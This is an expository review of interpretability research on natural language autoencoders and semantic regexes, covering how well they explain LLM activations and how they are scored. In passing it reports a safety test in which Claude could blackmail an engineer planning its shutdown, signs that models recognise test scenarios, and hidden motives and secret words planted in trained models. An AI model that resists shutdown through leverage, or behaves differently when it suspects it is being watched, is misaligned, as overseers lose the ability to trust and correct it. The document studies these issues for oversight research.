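In May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a method for getting free-text explanations without first choosing a neuron. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation, the full vector that one layer produces at one token, and a second to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The score is used to train the models, whereas GPT-4's neuron descriptions were scored only after they were written. The second model reads the descriptions, as the simulator did in the neuron project, but it learns alongside the model that writes them. The two can therefore come to rely on words in ways that a human reader wouldn't expect.

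### From activation to text and back

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a more restricted form, in this case English. The researchers make two modified copies of a target model, whose own weights they leave unchanged. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The researchers insert the activation at a placeholder token in this prompt, and the verbalizer writes four or five short snippets. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the snippets and outputs a vector.

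Let *h* be the activation, *z* the text and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction. Training reduces the loss

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

over many activations and the texts that the verbalizer writes for them. The researchers scale every activation to length 1, so a text has to convey only its direction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a choice of words and small changes to its weights don't alter a given text smoothly. In the versions for open models, it writes several texts for the same activation, each text earns a reward of −‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖², and training makes the better ones more likely.

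Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The models for three versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30 percent of what it would be for someone who always guessed the mean. The typical distance from the true activation is still √0.3, or about 55 percent, of what it was, so a good deal of the activation doesn't survive the round trip.

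The loss does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs that started from plain copies of the target model, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The researchers therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and listed what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to continue them. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, although the summaries were guesses, since Claude saw only the passages and not the activations.

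The other safeguard is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). It lowers the reward as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had just after the warm start. An unreadable code might rebuild activations better, but it would incur a larger penalty. The texts are readable because they imitate Claude's summaries, not because readable text is the best way to rebuild a vector.

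### Claims that nobody listed beforehand

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the verbalizer's texts repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was really Russian, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples.

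The main gain from using free text is that the verbalizer can describe things no one decided in advance to look for. A sparse autoencoder has a fixed list of features, which may have no entry for an English speaker who is secretly Russian. Probes and activation oracles both need someone to decide what to look for. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?" Its training requires examples for which researchers already know the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built some oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10 percent. A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without using much information from the activation. The verbalizer has no such hint because no one asks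 it a question.

The gain may be smaller than the Russian case suggests. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described four behaviours from the Anthropic paper to two older Claude models without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses at the cause each time. For every behaviour, the cause reported in the Anthropic paper was among the first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts. For the language switching, it was Claude Opus 4.1's first guess in nine out of ten attempts. So English can express these hypotheses, but a model without access to the activations could often have proposed them too.

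Free text can also attribute beliefs to a model. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. Claude declined without mentioning any suspicion that it was being tested, but a verbalizer text included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, reports signs of such suspicion on 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. More realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates.

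These results show that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this something need not be a belief, because a state that registered only artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes in the same way. The word "believes" therefore raises the same problem here as "holds" did in the adder.

A critic can test GPT-4's description of a neuron on any new sentence, but a verbalizer text describes only one activation, at one token of one input. A text about a planned rhyme in one poem therefore can't be tested on another poem. Anyone who wants a general hypothesis has to generalize from many texts, as the researchers did when they counted mentions of languages across five transcripts. The verbalizer's output is also partly random, so a second run on the same activation can produce a different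 text.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

In the paper's most direct test, the prompt asks for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Opus 4.6 usually ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model starts that line, the verbalizer's text already mentions rabbits repeatedly. The model may have chosen its rhyme in advance.

To find out, the researchers edited the text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other:

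Δ = *R*(edited text) − *R*(original text)

Then they added this difference to the real activation at the line break:

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The parameter α sets the steering strength. At 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One second line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

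An interchange intervention would have needed a second poem, about a mouse, to supply the new activation. Here the activation comes from an edited sentence instead, so the test is quick to set up for almost any claim. The result is good evidence that the direction linked to these words influences the rhyme.

The changed rhyme is not evidence for the rest of the text. Both versions of the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which Anthropic gives as an example of a hallucination because the prompt contained nothing like it. The phrase's contribution should largely cancel in the subtraction, so the rhyme would have changed in much the same way whether the phrase was true or false. The changed rhyme also only partly supports the claim about rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a vector that simply made the word "mouse" more likely would produce the same endings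 without any plan.

They also tried something closer to a replacement test, replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text. This didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 when applied at a layer where earlier researchers had located the planning. The failure in Opus may mean that the plan matters most at another layer, that it is spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction loses too much information.

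A second experiment avoids the problem with the word "mouse". A user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gives an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common than with a random vector, although the edit didn't tell the model which number to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captures what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading: the vector carries the content of the edit, and the model reacts as if its prompt had stated that even numbers incur a penalty. On either reading the activation influences the choice, but only the first treats it as a belief. The effect is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's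 public interface.

### Right themes and wrong details

Some claims in these texts are easy to check because they concern the input passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 texts into separate claims and compare each one with the passage. About 64 percent of claims about themes were right, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people or things and 24 percent of claims about specific details. Most of the false claims, which researchers call confabulations, are at least related to the passage. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the passage hadn't mentioned.

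The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, while the writing got worse. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the texts for themes, giving more weight to repeated claims, and confirming anything important by another method.

The advice is sensible, but themes are safer partly because they rule out less. "This is about Korean history" fits far more passages than "this mentions King Jungjong", so a reader who keeps only the themes loses much of the detail that made free text attractive. The figures also cover only claims about the input. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model plans or believes, the claims people most want to rely on.

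An independent study, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), found higher error rates in smaller models. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76 and 93 percent of the claims contradicted the passage or had no support in it. The researchers also trained their own versions for three open models. In these, an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

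A text can evidently carry a lot of information even when its sentences are mostly false. Given only a text from one of the released autoencoders, another language model could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

### How a false sentence can rebuild an activation

Lek and colleagues used one passage which states that the singer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's text gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the last two look a bit like "Grizzell", and together they convey that the passage reveals someone's real name. That may well be enough to bring the reconstruction closer to the original activation. The loss measures only the distance between these two vectors, so a false name that reduces it gets more reward than a true statement that doesn't.

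Šekrst and Geld describe this as the difference between identifying a state and explaining it. Suppose a text reads "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The first half may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation. The second half, the explanation, could then be false without lowering the reward, as long as its wording didn't make the reconstruction less accurate. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a similar reading of work by Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a closely related method. Chalnev's texts picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip was working, not that the descriptions were good.

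True information can also go unrewarded. Lek and colleagues show that if *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit a text, the lowest loss that any reconstructor can reach for that text is

2 − 2‖*μ*‖

when all vectors have length 1. Imagine that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The four directions average to zero, so the best possible loss is 2. A text that correctly states "it's horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the loss is still 2. Lek and colleagues propose a different training signal that can reward such information, by having the reconstructor clean up a noisy copy of the activation with the text's help. In their experiments it kept most of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in false claims.

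The two models can develop a private code. Suppose the verbalizer always writes "silver" when an object is gold, and the reconstructor learns to turn "silver" into the vector for gold. The loss falls just as it would if the text were true. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes like this in all five runs of the standard training, using small artificial settings where the facts behind every activation were known exactly. When Dingeto used a reconstructor that had not been trained on the verbalizer's texts, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 percent to 8–23 percent, while true claims kept their effect.

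Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their own texts, shuffled the parts and translated the texts into French to look for hidden codes. The FVE dropped only slightly, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording, style or order. It is weaker evidence against a code made of false statements, because translating a word like "silver" into French preserves its meaning.

Dingeto tested a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and found that replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound, since the test misses some claims that matter. But the reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the text's gist.

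A robustness study that Lek and colleagues cite tested the role of the warm start, also on Qwen2.5-7B, by comparing two autoencoders. One was first trained on ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. They ended with almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated 7.6 percent of the first autoencoder's claims true and only 0.7 percent of the second's. The first had started at 21 percent, so training for reconstruction made it less accurate.

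Training did remove material that was useless for reconstruction. When every summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the verbalizer dropped that sentence within 100 training steps. The deliberately false summaries were still useful for reconstruction because they stayed loosely on topic and almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly. The study used one small model and less data than Anthropic did, so its error rates don't apply to Opus 4.6, but they show that two autoencoders with nearly equal FVE can differ tenfold in how often their claims are true.

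### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

A text that explains why a model did something should help people predict what the model would do under different conditions. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and looks for its cause by editing the prompt.

In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B was explaining code with a function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it incorrectly described `randomNum(10, 2)` as returning values from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

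Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it shifted the rate by at most 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. Some predictors could also call a tool up to five times to read Gemma's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder with a description for each feature.

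The scores below cover 1,294 claims. Each score is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor sees | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
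| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with more tool calls, more tokens per call, better prompts or a second target model.

The predictors used the autoencoder's texts. In one case, the texts correctly showed that Gemma was repeating a memorized association. In another, Gemma had filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", by copying a default value from elsewhere in the prompt. The texts were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Overall, the autoencoder made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on edits that had an effect and rose from 74 to 81 percent on edits that didn't.

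The texts usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour. English can express causal links, so the language doesn't prevent such statements. Perhaps a single activation doesn't contain the link, which may lie in the weights that connect one activation to the next. Or perhaps the activation does contain it and current tools fail to extract it.

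The same kinds of tools have done better on models that researchers trained to hide something. Anthropic reports that automated auditors without access to one model's training data uncovered its hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3 percent of the time without one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to keep a word secret. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's, put the difference into words, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. Karvonen and colleagues think such secrets are easier to find because they stand out as something absent from the prompt. In CHIVE, the cause is in the prompt, and the difficulty is recognizing which part matters.

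Samuel Marks, who supervised the CHIVE project and also worked on the autoencoders, commented on the result under the project's post, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. Marks considers the test fair and counts the outcome against the tools, but adds that the test favours methods that use only behaviour, because every correct answer comes from editing a prompt. Marks expects the tools to be most useful where such edits are hard to make. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it has recognized a test, and it is very difficult to write a scenario that offers a chance of serious harm and still looks real. In such cases it is also hard to check whether a tool's text is right. The post recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence only.

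## Semantic regexes, a restricted language for describing features

If English sentences about features are too loose to test, one remedy is to limit the kinds of sentence the explainer can use. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small language for describing the features that sparse autoencoders find. An ordinary regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that a computer can search for in text, such as four digits in a row. A semantic regex can also contain categories of meaning, such as colours or musicians, which no pattern of characters captures. *Semantic Regexes* also compares the language with free-text descriptions of the same features.

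### Formulas built from a fixed list of concepts

An earlier paper, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), also composed descriptions from standard parts, using logical formulas built from a fixed list of concepts and the operators AND, OR and NOT. It described 512 neurons in an image network that recognizes scenes. The concepts came from a collection of images with labels for 1,105 things, including objects, parts and colours. One neuron received the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

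A formula like this covers a definite set of pixels, because the labels specify which pixels show water and which are blue. Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active on the 0.5 percent of pixels where its activation was highest. They scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the neuron's set and the formula's set divided by the number in at least one of them. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels and a formula covers 100, with 50 in common, the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. To find a good formula, they started from single concepts, added one concept at a time and kept the ten best formulas at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this search can miss the best formula, and that checking every candidate would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

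Longer formulas fitted better, raising the average IoU from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. A neuron labeled "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields, and the longer formula raised its IoU from 0.05 to 0.17. These scores are still low. An IoU of 0.099 corresponds to an F1 of 0.18, while GPT-4's best neuron descriptions averaged 0.56 in the 2023 audit. Pixels and strings are too different for a close comparison, however.

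The formulas don't need a reader to interpret them, but they can contain only concepts on the list. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The neuron seems to detect vertical rails, which weren't on the list. If they had been, the formula could have been one concept long. Mu and Andreas also warn that the absence of an explanation doesn't prove that a network lacks the concept.

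An exact formula can also reveal little about a neuron. Mu and Andreas studied a second network, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, and found a formula for one of its neurons with an IoU of 0.586. The formula covers every pair in which the first sentence contains a noun and the second does not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Most pairs probably meet that condition, so the score may show only that the neuron is active on more than half of them. Mu and Andreas marked this neuron as "unclear".

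Mu and Andreas tested some formulas by changing the input. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole", so they coloured the water in a picture blue, and the network answered "grotto" instead. The predicted change also occurred in several other networks. But colouring the water changes the activations of many neurons at once, and Mu and Andreas caution against treating such explanations as causal proof. The formulas also describe only a neuron's highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, tried to address this by fitting formulas to several ranges of activation.

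### Symbols, lexemes and fields

Semantic regexes have three primitives. A symbol matches an exact string, so `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" in "a splash of color". A lexeme matches a word and its grammatical variants, so `[:lexeme color:]` also matches "colors" and "coloring". A field matches members of a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

Modifiers combine these into longer patterns. Writing two patterns side by side means the second follows the first, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes a part optional. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy". The context modifier limits a pattern to texts on a certain subject. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches the colour in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".

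Boggust and colleagues chose these parts by reading thousands of features on Neuronpedia, a website that collects features with the texts that activate them. They added a primitive or modifier when a pattern kept recurring, and stopped when they could describe every feature they examined. The language therefore suits patterns that people notice in activating text. It cannot express how strongly a feature responds, what the feature does to the model's output, or that a word has already appeared in the text.

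The language also has no NOT operator. To describe water that isn't blue, someone would have to write the whole phrase inside a field, as in `[:field water that is not blue:]`. Any English phrase can go into a field or a context, so Boggust and colleagues can name things like vertical rails, which Mu and Andreas couldn't name with their closed list. But the text inside a field or context is then free text again.

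### One feature in both languages

One feature of GPT-2 is active on clock times followed by "p.m.". The free-text description was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format", and the semantic regex was `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. They divide up strings differently:

| String | Free text | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|
| "7 p.m." | included | included |
| "7 a.m." | undecided | excluded |
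| "seven in the evening" | undecided | excluded |
| "p.m." with no hour | undecided | excluded |
| "7 P.M." | included | undecided |
| "tomorrow p.m." | undecided | undecided |

The free text doesn't make clear whether "7 a.m." matches, because "specifically" could mean "only" or "above all", as it could in GPT-4's description of the punctuation neuron. The semantic regex settles three of the strings that the free text leaves open. It doesn't settle "7 P.M.", because Boggust and colleagues left open whether a symbol also matches the same string with different capitals, so the explainer model sometimes wrote `[:symbol fruit:]` and sometimes added a second symbol for "Fruit". Whether "tomorrow p.m." matches depends on whether "tomorrow" counts as a time.

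A semantic regex can also fail to show which part of the match activates the feature. In one example that Boggust and colleagues gave the explainer model, the feature activates only on "the" in phrases such as "three times the rate", according to the explanation. The semantic regex covers the number, "times the" and the amount that follows, so someone who sees only the regex can't tell that "the" activates the feature.

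### The comparison with free text

Boggust and colleagues described 100 features per layer from each of three sets. One set came from GPT-2 Small, and the other two came from Google's Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer. The language model GPT-4o mini wrote every description and served as the reader. The study compared the semantic regexes with two free-text methods. Token-act-pair follows OpenAI's neuron project and lists the activation next to each token. Max-acts comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and marks the strongly activating words in 20 excerpts.

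Six scores measured the results. Four of them, clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness, come from *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The other two, detection and fuzzing, work as in the studies of random networks, and guessing scores 0.5 on them. For clarity, GPT-4o mini writes texts that fit the description, and the researchers compare the feature's activations on these texts with its activations on random ones. If *A* is the probability that a written text activates the feature more than a random one, clarity is |2*A* − 1|, so a clarity of 0.68 means that the written text activates the feature more 84 percent of the time. For responsiveness and purity, GPT-4o mini rates how well existing texts fit the description. Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity, and purity drops when texts that don't fit are among those with the highest activations. Faithfulness involves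 an intervention.

Each cell below gives the average for max-acts and then for semantic regexes:

| Score | GPT-2 | Gemma-2, 16k | Gemma-2, 65k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.47 |
| Detection | 0.86 / 0.81 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Responsiveness | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.75 / 0.59 |
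| Faithfulness | 0.52 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.40 / 0.28 |

Boggust and colleagues' statistical test supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that semantic regexes match the accuracy of natural language. The test, for non-inferiority, checks whether the data rule out that the new method is worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, here 5 percent. A method can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse. Semantic regexes passed in 5 of the 18 combinations in the table: clarity for all three sets, detection for GPT-2 only, and responsiveness for the larger Gemma set only.

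Failing such a test doesn't by itself prove that a method is worse, but purity was lower by 0.12 to 0.19 over more than a thousand features per set, which is far outside the margin and too large a difference to attribute to chance. The pass on detection for GPT-2 was narrow, with rounded averages 0.05 apart. Boggust and colleagues list a larger gap for GPT-2 on their results page, 0.88 against 0.81, apparently from a different sample.

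Semantic regexes beat token-act-pair on clarity for all three sets, and on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for two of them, but that advantage depended on the model. When Boggust and colleagues repeated the test on 520 GPT-2 features with the more capable GPT-4o, token-act-pair did better than semantic regexes on every measure except clarity. On purity, for example, token-act-pair scored 0.84 and semantic regexes scored 0.74.

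These scores suggest that semantic regexes tend to be too narrow. A narrow description scores well on clarity because every text written from it activates the feature. It scores worse on measures that start from existing texts because it misses some that activate the feature. The audit found roughly the opposite problem in simulation scores, which did not penalize overly broad descriptions.

Several differences besides the language may have affected the result. The explainer was given 10 excerpts to write a semantic regex but 20 for max-acts, and the threshold for marking a word as active was lower. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices of this kind account for most of the variation in such scores. The number of excerpts probably mattered little, though, since Puri and colleagues found that increasing it from 5 to 50 raised purity only from 0.67 to 0.71 on similar features.

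A more serious problem is that GPT-4o mini, which reads the descriptions, was trained on vast amounts of English but learned semantic regexes from a few lines of instructions. Boggust and colleagues report that it made grammatical errors both in writing and in scoring them. Some of the instructions were also confusing. The prompt for clarity includes an example with a primitive called "topic", which the language doesn't have. One example in the detection prompt pairs `[:symbol you guys:]` with a text that contains "you guys" and gives "no match" as the correct answer, although the free-text prompt has the same mistake. An ordinary text search would have found that string without error. The low scores may therefore reflect GPT-4o mini's difficulty with the language as much as weaknesses in the language itself.

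The scoring also misses one possible benefit of exact wording. For responsiveness and purity, GPT-4o mini rated each text as a clear fit, a partial fit or no fit, and the researchers discarded the partial fits, where vague wording does the most harm. When Puri and colleagues had GPT-4o rate texts against free-text descriptions, it rated about 9 percent as partial fits. GPT-4o mini agreed on only 45 percent of those, compared with 93 percent of the texts GPT-4o rated as no fit.

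### What the steering score tests

The faithfulness score is the only one of the six that changes the network. The subject model continues ten random texts, first with the feature switched off and then with the feature at 1, 10 and 100 times the highest activation on record. GPT-4o mini judges how many continuations fit the description. If *R*₀ is the share that fit with the feature off, and *R* is the largest share at any of the three strengths, the score is

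(*R* − *R*₀) / (1 − *R*₀)

or zero if that is negative. If none of the ten continuations fit with the feature off, and 1, 4 and 2 of them fit at the three strengths, the score is 0.4.

This test is weaker than swapping activations in the adder, where the causal model implied a specific total for each swap. The semantic regex for "p.m." implies nothing about what the model will write when the feature is stronger. Puri and colleagues predict more clock times because they explicitly assume that a feature makes the model produce the same concept it responds to. A feature that helps the model choose the word after "p.m." would violate this assumption, and its semantic regex could score zero even if it described the input perfectly.

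Puri and colleagues found evidence of this mismatch. Descriptions based only on the words a feature promotes had the highest faithfulness of the methods they compared (0.29, against 0.21 for descriptions based on activating text), but lower clarity. They also note that the score can't detect when a feature suppresses a concept, and that nobody checks whether the steered text still makes sense. The coherence check matters because even the weakest steering equals the strongest recorded activation.

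Taking the best of three strengths can also raise the score by chance. If a description fits 5 percent of all continuations regardless of the feature's setting, then with ten texts at each setting, the score will be above zero about 55 percent of the time. A description that fits only "Advertisement" will almost never score above zero by chance, so part of free text's advantage on this score may come from its breadth.

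The choice of reader model also affects the scores. In the results page's GPT-2 runs labelled GPT-4o, faithfulness is 0.06 for max-acts and 0.11 for semantic regexes. With GPT-4o mini, the scores are 0.32 and 0.21. Because changing the model reverses the order of the two methods, these scores are poor evidence about either method.

### Shorter and more repeatable descriptions

Semantic regexes were shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 139 for max-acts and 55 for token-act-pair. In one case, a long sentence about the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference" became `[:symbol 54:]`.

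Semantic regexes were also more consistent. Boggust and colleagues took five features from each layer of GPT-2 and described each one five times, using different samples of activating text. The semantic regexes were identical 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent for token-act-pair and 0.0 percent for max-acts. This consistency helps find duplicate features. For example, two features in different layers of Gemma-2 were both active on "Advertisement". The free-text method described one as a word and the other as "advertisement markers", but both got the same semantic regex.

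Exact repetition is a poor measure of whether descriptions agree in meaning, because it requires identical wording. A 139-character sentence will hardly ever recur word for word, even if every version makes the same claim. Semantic regexes can also vary without a change of meaning. For example, `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` is a clumsy way to write `[:symbol German:]`.

Repeatable wording makes a claim easier to check, because everyone tests the same sentence, but it doesn't make the claim more falsifiable. If a language contained only the sentence "any text", its descriptions would always be identical and would rule out nothing. `[:symbol Advertisement:]` predicts that the feature will be inactive on "advert" and "commercial", so a single counterexample would count against it. `[:field marketing:]` could be just as repeatable but would rule out much less.

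A wrong description can also be repeatable. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) treat truth and stability as separate questions. To measure stability, they randomly resample the original dataset 100 times, find the best concept for a neuron on each resample, and count how often each concept is chosen. They prove that the frequently chosen concepts are likely to include the right one, but only if it is on the list of candidates and fits better than all the others by some margin. They imagine a medical model with a neuron that seems to detect cloudy lungs in X-rays but really responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its images. If "hospital markings" isn't on the list, "cloudy lungs" could be chosen on every resample.

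A fixed grammar lets researchers count things that would be hard to count in English. Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write semantic regexes for 1,000 features per layer, and found that the regexes for later layers have more parts, with lexemes becoming rarer and fields more common. This fits Heap and colleagues' finding that features of trained networks depend less on particular tokens in deeper layers. But the counts measure the model's descriptions, so they show that later features are harder to describe in this language, not necessarily that the features are more complex.

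### People reading semantic regexes

The researchers who audited GPT-4's descriptions expected that people would need training to read a structured language. Boggust and colleagues tested this with 24 AI experts from their own organization and 12 features of GPT-2. Each participant saw three features described in free text and three others described as semantic regexes. For each feature, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss, so participants had to understand what the pattern excluded to score high.

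Participants did at least as well with the semantic regex as with the free text on 9 of the 12 features. For the "p.m." feature, everyone who read the semantic regex included "p.m." in their phrases, while one reader of the free text took it to mean any time in the evening. Another feature was active on variants of "expected to". The free text added that the phrase indicates anticipation, so a participant offered a sentence about the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but the sentence activated the feature strongly. The semantic regex, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, did not include this distracting detail.

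Free-text descriptions were much better for two features. One feature activated on days of the week within full sentences. People who read `[:field days of the week:]` often wrote just "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The free-text description mentioned specific events, which led people to write longer phrases with higher activations. The semantic regex was accurate but incomplete, because the language cannot express that a feature activates more strongly on a day when it appears in a sentence.

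Most participants used the language correctly after seeing a single example, and they asked more questions about the free text than about the semantic regexes. So the worry about training seems exaggerated, at least for experts. But the study was small, with about six readers for each version of each description, and Boggust and colleagues chose only features for which both descriptions were accurate. The results therefore show how well people read accurate semantic regexes, but not how often an explainer model will produce one.

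### What a reader still has to decide

A reader of `[:field musician:]` must still decide what counts as a musician, despite the formal notation. In one case, the expression described a feature that was active on the names of famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but it also wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate the feature. Boggust and colleagues propose the more specific `[:field musician.name:]`, but a reader would still have to decide whether a singing actor belongs.

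Computer scientists have worked out what it would take to remove this gap. Huang, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Testing for Semantic Regular Expressions*, study a separate language in which a pattern can consult an oracle, meaning any outside source that answers yes or no. Let *r* be a pattern and *q* a question, such as "Is this a city?". The combined pattern matches

{*w* : *r* matches *w*, and the oracle answers yes to *q* about *w*}

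This definition is exact except for the oracle's answers. A database oracle gives the same answer every time. If the oracle is a language model, the researchers set its randomness to zero and store each answer for reuse. Boggust and colleagues did neither. They ran GPT-4o mini with some randomness, so the same string could count as a musician in one call and not in the next.

With a fixed oracle, `[:field musician:]` would become a formal hypothesis, but changing the oracle would change the hypothesis. The oracle also gives a defender of the hypothesis some leeway. *Sharp Two-Round Adaptivity and Round Hierarchies for Semantic Regular Expressions* (2026) notes that without negation, extra "yes" answers can only add strings to a pattern. The same holds for the language of Boggust and colleagues. If a feature is active on "conductor", a generous reader can always stretch "musician" to cover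 it without removing any string from the pattern. This becomes a problem only when someone tests other conductors and finds the feature inactive.

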